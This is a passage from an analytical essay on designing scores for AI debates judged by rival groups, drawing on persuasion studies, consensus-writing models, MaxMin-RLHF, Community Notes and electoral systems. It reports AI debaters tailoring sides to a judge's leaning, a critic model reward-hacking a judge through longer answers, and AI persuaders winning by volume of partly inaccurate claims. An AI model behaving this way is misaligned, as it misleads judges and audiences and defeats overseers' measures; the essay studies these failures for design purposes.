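The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, prepared in advance, and could earn cash bonuses. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started fairly opposed (at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among those who started fairly supportive (at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues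 think this difference may partly be a ceiling effect, which random assignment doesn't remove.

The designer of a debate panel could drop the first vote and rely on control judges instead. Judges who vote only once can't fake a conversion, though a partisan in the control group could still misstate her view. But the measured change would be noisier. If a group of 20 judges is evenly split, the difference between their final share and that of 20 separate control judges has a standard deviation of about 0.16 from chance alone. If the same 20 people vote twice and their answers correlate at 0.8, it is about 0.07. A control group of 400, which the designer could reuse for every debate on the same question, would lower the 0.16 only to 0.11.

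Model judges make it much easier to measure changed minds. A designer can ask a persona for its view without showing it the debate, then show the debate to a fresh copy and ask again. The second copy doesn't see the first answer, so it has no earlier vote to stay consistent with. The first answer is a useful baseline only if the persona resembles the people it represents.

#### What produces the change?

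Even a clean measurement of belief change can reward bad arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per AI conversation. Across types of persuader, the number of such claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People seemed mostly unable to notice the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

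When the experimenters limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that a debater would learn to pack in claims whether it was rewarded for belief change or for final agreement. These conversations had no opponent to expose false claims, but even an opponent could not rebut 37 claims in one short reply. A strict word limit therefore seems worthwhile under either measure.

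### Waiting before the second vote

A debater could also win by stirring up enthusiasm that soon fades. Asking judges again weeks or months later would reward only lasting changes of mind.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people rate the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They hadn't registered this follow-up in advance. They argue that an effect lasting months is unlikely to come from people telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear, which is a risk with any immediate second vote.

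A reward that arrives ten months late is of little use in training, and effects this small would be too hard to detect in a single debate. With yes-or-no votes and an evenly split population, a designer would need about 5,000 judges and 5,000 controls to measure a difference with a standard error of one percentage point. Follow-up is more practical as an occasional audit. A designer could pool hundreds of debates and check whether one style of argument, such as answering objections or listing statistics, has longer-lasting effects than another.

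### Approval without persuasion

Scores for belief change and final agreement both depend on judges' positions on the question, so neither score rises when a judge keeps her position but comes to think much better of the other side. Robert Rosenkranz, the founder of Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that he often meets people who voted the same way twice but were surprised to find the opposing arguments "intellectually respectable". He counts that as a victory. It is also close to what Ovadya and Thorburn mean by bridging, which doesn't require people to end up believing the same things.

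Research on bridging sometimes treats approval as a sign of persuasion. In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) propose using diverse approval to choose replies to misinformation on social media. They imagine one group inclined to believe a false claim and another inclined to doubt it. A reply that only the believers like probably repeats the falsehood, while one that only the doubters like may be correct but won't change the believers' minds. A reply that both groups like is likely to be a correction that persuades.

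This is sensible for factual corrections, since it is hard to find a correction helpful while thinking it false. Even there, approval ratings show whether people found the reply useful, and may not show what they now believe. Peng and Grimmelmann describe, for example, a note pointing out that Representative Lauren Boebert had voted against legislation she implicitly took credit for in a post. A supporter could accept this, rate the note helpful and still support her.

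In a debate about values, approval and persuasion can differ even more. A judge who wants less immigration might think an argument about duties to refugees is honest and well made, but still give more weight to rents in her town. Suppose that, of 100 hostile judges, 60 call one argument fair and 5 change sides, while 25 call another fair and 15 change sides. The first argument would win on approval and the second on belief change.

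The wording of the question put to judges therefore matters as much as the scoring formula. "Was this a good argument?", "Did it describe your view fairly?" and "Which policy do you now support?" can each produce a different winner, and a designer who records only "approve" won't know which question the judges were answering. Debaters can also easily exploit a score based only on approval. A debater assigned to defend higher immigration could agree with most of what restrictionists say, earn high marks from them for fairness, and barely defend its own side.

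## Do contestants argue differently when they must win over rival groups?

Contestants probably do argue differently when they must win over rival groups, but there is little direct evidence. The calculations in earlier sections show which arguments a score would reward, but not whether a contestant would discover those arguments or change its style to make them. The closest real cases are models that write statements for divided groups, AI debaters facing a single judge, contributors to Community Notes, and politicians who need votes from rival communities. In several of these cases, the rule may have changed who won without changing how the contestants argued.

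### Models that write for a divided group

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built to write statements that a small group would endorse. Four or five UK participants each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. A formula combined these predictions to pick one draft, which the group rated from 1 to 7.

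On questions that had divided a group, 65.6% of the statements were less divisive than the original policy proposal. In 40.8% of those rounds, a statement won at least mild agreement from everyone. The model also tailored its statements to the people it was writing for. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, but ratings of the writing's quality hardly differed.

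The model's statement can include a minority's reasons but leave out its conclusion, as an example on speed limits shows. Two participants thought the limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate but should be enforced more strictly, and that drivers could be taught how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

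The researchers also compared the mean, the product and the minimum as ways of combining the predictions, and found no reliable differences in the average or lowest rating. This is limited evidence that the choice of formula doesn't matter, because they used the formula only to choose among 16 drafts by the same writer. They had fine-tuned that writer on statements people rated as high quality, regardless of how much they agreed with them. Choosing drafts by their predicted group score also added much less to agreement than the fine-tuning had. A writer trained for a long time on the minimum might behave quite differently from one trained on the mean.

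#### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further with the Habermas Machine, which they introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that participants rank the system's four best drafts and respond in writing to the winner. The system then uses their criticisms to write a new version. The study involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators.

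The statements seem to have shifted toward the minority while the participants shifted toward the majority. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that support still tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones. Both can be true, since a dissenter who sees her objection in the text may find the majority's position easier to accept.

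Work from 2025 and 2026 also criticises the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the theory of Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, because Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) points to an alternative by Fish and colleagues (2025), who select several statements that proportionally represent a population's opinions, so a minority could keep a statement of its own.

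A debate differs from both experiments because each debater has a side to defend. The consensus writers had no opponent and could drop any conclusion that people disliked. A debater assigned to argue for more immigration has to keep defending that position while finding reasons that restrictionists will accept.

#### Training on the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a minimum rule to training the language model that does the writing. It sorts users into groups by their preferences and learns a separate reward model for each group. At every training step, it updates the language model to raise the reward for whichever group currently has the lowest.

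The researchers first tested a single reward model trained on the choices of two groups. When the groups were equal in size, it predicted the choices of both with 67% to 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on those predictions would often be rewarded for answers the smaller group liked less.

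They then trained language models on three pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The table gives the results for the group that was in the minority when the groups were unequal in size.

| Training method | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served group at each step | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
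| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

Helping the minority did not appear to hurt the other group, which did slightly better under the new method than under the ten-to-one model. But the new method learned from equal numbers of users from each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The gains over that row are 8, 2 and 3 percentage points, and with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Much of the improvement over the ten-to-one model seems to come from balancing the groups.

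The preferences were also easier to reconcile than most political ones. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. In the larger experiments, GPT-4 also stood in for the human annotators. These results show that training on the worst-served group can change what a model writes, but they provide little evidence about groups whose demands conflict.

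### AI debaters and the judge in front of them

The models studied by Carro and colleagues tended to pick the side that suited the judge, whether they were debating an opponent or addressing the judge alone.

Each description gave the judge a single leaning. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a panel whose members lean in opposite directions. With such a panel, a debater might side with the larger camp, return to its original view, or look for a position vague enough for both camps to accept. We can't tell which from this experiment, and its models weren't trained on the verdicts.

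*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes debaters that did learn from verdicts. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. The debaters' rewards added up to one. In early runs, the critic began writing much longer responses and won nearly every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers.

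Limiting criticisms to 150 words restored the balance. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer imposes some restriction like this. They acknowledge that a tight limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Exploitation developed faster with an even weaker judge, but an extra round of rebuttal made up for this.

The same experiments suggest that instructions matter less than rewards. Models prompted to behave badly still became more accurate with training, and debate improved them more than training a single model on the judge's verdicts did. Telling a debater to treat both camps fairly may likewise have little lasting effect if the score rewards something else.

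Judges in rival groups could share this preference for long answers, for example if they are personas running on the same model, so combining their verdicts wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem.

### Contributors to Community Notes

On Community Notes, note writers are roughly like debaters and raters like judges, though many people do both. X has changed the incentives for each group.

The first change was the switch to scoring notes by their intercept in early 2022. As described earlier, the division in estimated positions narrowed and negative interactions rose. Bertani and colleagues also measured how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps, based on their positive and negative ratings of each other's notes. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect split, the figure fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Contributors apparently criticised one another more often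 but less consistently along camp lines.

Contributors had some reason to adapt because a banner told them that notes now required agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed. The division also narrowed gradually, as it would if people were learning. But the number of people submitting ratings roughly doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. When the researchers included only contributors active in both periods, the change in contributors' positions shrank by about a third and the change in notes' positions by about half. Newcomers may account for a good part of the result.

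Even the remaining change in notes could come from a change in raters rather than in how authors wrote. The model estimates a note's slant from its ratings, so the same note would look less partisan if its raters had become less partisan.

#### When raters are rewarded for agreement

The second change came in September 2022, when X began scoring raters by whether their ratings matched each note's eventual status. New contributors needed a high enough score before they could write notes, and authors could lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their latest five were rated unhelpful.

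*Auditing the Auditors* finds signs that raters with minority views moved towards the majority. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their own position fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

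The researchers explain this with a simple model in which a contributor reports

ρ × her own opinion + (1 − ρ) × the verdict she expects

The weight a rater puts on her own opinion, ρ, is between 0 and 1 and is lower for more controversial notes. With ρ at 0.5, a rater who would give a note 0.2 but expects the verdict to be 0.8 reports 0.5. A bridging score would count her report as real agreement.

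This evidence is also observational, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. The two studies report similar drops in division after different rule changes, as they would if division were already falling as the programme grew. Bertani and colleagues suggest that scoring raters encouraged negative ratings, because pointing out an obvious flaw is easier than verifying a note's sources. But X introduced that scoring in the last month of their data, so it can't explain much of the rise.

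The second change rewarded people for predicting the outcome, while a cross-ideology score rewards a debater for gaining support from both groups. Its lesson is therefore mostly about how to treat judges. Judges who were paid for matching the final verdict would have a reason to hide the disagreement that the score is supposed to measure. *Auditing the Auditors* proposes giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is predictable from their own past positions, whether or not they agree with the majority. On Community Notes data, this reduced average prediction error by 5.7%.

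### Comments on Facebook

Goldberg and colleagues report that in 2021 Meta added "diverse engagement" to its ranking of Facebook comments. A comment moved up if dissimilar users reacted to it positively. Meta measured similarity using a summary of each user's social connections and past activity, which didn't directly record their politics.

In internal tests, the change reduced polarising content, views of bullying comments and violations of community standards. Users described civic and political comments that drew positive engagement from a diverse audience as healthier, and total comment views rose by 0.69%. Nieman Lab, drawing on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, writes that comments liked by diverse audiences were much less likely to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

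All of these improvements could have occurred without anyone writing differently, because the system could have picked better comments from those already available. Nieman Lab argues that such a ranking encourages people to consider how the other side will receive their posts. That is plausible, particularly since Meta also saw gains from promoting users whose past posts had earned diverse approval. But Goldberg and colleagues leave incentives for content producers to future experiments, so the tests they describe don't settle whether people adapted.

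### Candidates who need votes from rival communities

Politicians resemble debaters more closely because they argue against opponents to win over an audience. Some electoral systems require or encourage them to seek votes from more than one ethnic or regional group. In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), the political scientist Donald Horowitz argued that politicians become more moderate when they depend on votes from outside their own group.

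#### Nigeria's regional requirement

Nigeria's 1979 constitution required a winning presidential candidate to get the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the 19 states. This is similar to a minimum rule with a pass mark, except that a candidate could fail in a third of the states. Shehu Shagari won with about 34% of the national vote. He reached a quarter in 12 states and fell short in a 13th, and the Supreme Court ruled this enough.

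Horowitz saw the result as evidence that the rule could produce a president with support across ethnic groups. But a candidate can also satisfy it by recruiting local leaders who deliver votes in return for jobs or public money, without changing what he says to anyone. The rule also did not preserve elected government. The army seized power at the end of 1983, after an election that drew allegations of fraud.

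#### Second preferences in Papua New Guinea

Under the alternative vote, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first preferences, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next choice marked on it. A candidate who can't win on her own group's votes alone therefore has a reason to ask a rival's supporters to rank her second.

The political scientist Benjamin Reilly studied this question in Papua New Guinea, where voters often support a candidate from their own clan. In *Democracy in Divided Societies* (2001), he describes how candidates in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 elections campaigned outside their home areas for second preferences and formed alliances with rivals. The country then adopted a system in which voters chose one candidate and the one with the most votes won. Candidates could now win by mobilising a small, loyal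 base, and Reilly found that campaigns became more hostile.

Comparing two voting rules in the same country gives better evidence than comparing different countries. But the three early elections took place under Australian administration, when winning a seat brought less power and money than it did after independence. The number of candidates also grew over time. Papua New Guinea returned to a form of preferential voting for its general elections in 2007, but serious violence still accompanied the 2017 and 2022 elections.

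#### Fiji and the critics

Fiji adopted the alternative vote in its 1997 constitution, partly to encourage cooperation between indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent. In the first election under the new system, in 1999, the moderate parties from both communities that had negotiated the constitution did badly. A coup removed the elected government the following year. By 2006, two parties, each supported mainly by one community, held nearly all the seats.

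Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman argue in *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?* (2006) that the alternative vote failed to produce the promised moderation. One problem was that voters could adopt their party's ranking of the candidates with a single mark on the ballot, and most did. Party leaders could therefore trade second preferences in private without persuading any of the other community's voters. Horowitz replied in *Strategy Takes a Holiday* (2006) that the critics had neglected parties' strategic behavior.

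The alternative vote can also eliminate the candidate it is supposed to help. Suppose a hardliner from one community gets 35% of first preferences, a moderate from the same community gets 27%, and a candidate from the other community gets 38%. The moderate is eliminated first because she has the fewest first preferences. But if everyone who voted for the other community's candidate ranked her second, she would have beaten the hardliner by 65% to 35% in a direct contest.

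A debate score doesn't eliminate contestants in rounds, so that problem won't arise in the same form. The larger difference is that voters are choosing who will govern them. They may reject a rival community's candidate however persuasive or fair her arguments are. She can respond by making deals or changing her policies, which a debater with an assigned side can't do.

### Changed behaviour or different winners?

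Where behaviour clearly changed, contestants adapted to how the rule worked in practice, including its loopholes. The critic in the mathematics debates learned to write longer criticisms because longer ones won, and Fiji's party leaders bargained over preferences because the voting rules allowed it. The designers had instead hoped that the critic would make better criticisms and that the party leaders would appeal to the other community.

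In other cases, the rule may have changed only who won. Suppose, in the running example, that half the debaters always use argument P and half always use R. On the panel of 80 Left and 20 Right judges, raw approval selects P, while the equal-weight mean selects R. Switching from raw approval to the equal-weight mean would reduce the gap between Left and Right approval of the winning argument from 0.70 to 0.35, even though no debater had changed their argument.

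| Case | Does the contestant face an opponent? | Who decides? | Did contestants change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | No | Small groups with mixed opinions | The group score only chose among drafts |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | No | Simulated groups with different preferences | Yes, through training |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes, in the debates | One judge with a described leaning | They chose different sides, without training |
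| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Yes | One weaker model | Yes, through training |
| Community Notes | Not directly | Raters with different views | Raters perhaps, writers unclear |
| Facebook comments | No | Dissimilar users | Not established |
| Elections | Yes | Rival communities | Disputed |

Selection is a particular problem for the elections, because a new rule affects who runs as well as who wins. A moderate who had no chance under the old system may enter the race under the new one, which would make campaigns sound more conciliatory even if no politician had softened their tone.

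Training avoids this problem because researchers can compare the same model before and after. But neither of the two training studies tested a full cross-ideology debate, because the model trained on the worst-served group had no opponent and the trained debaters had no rival groups to satisfy.
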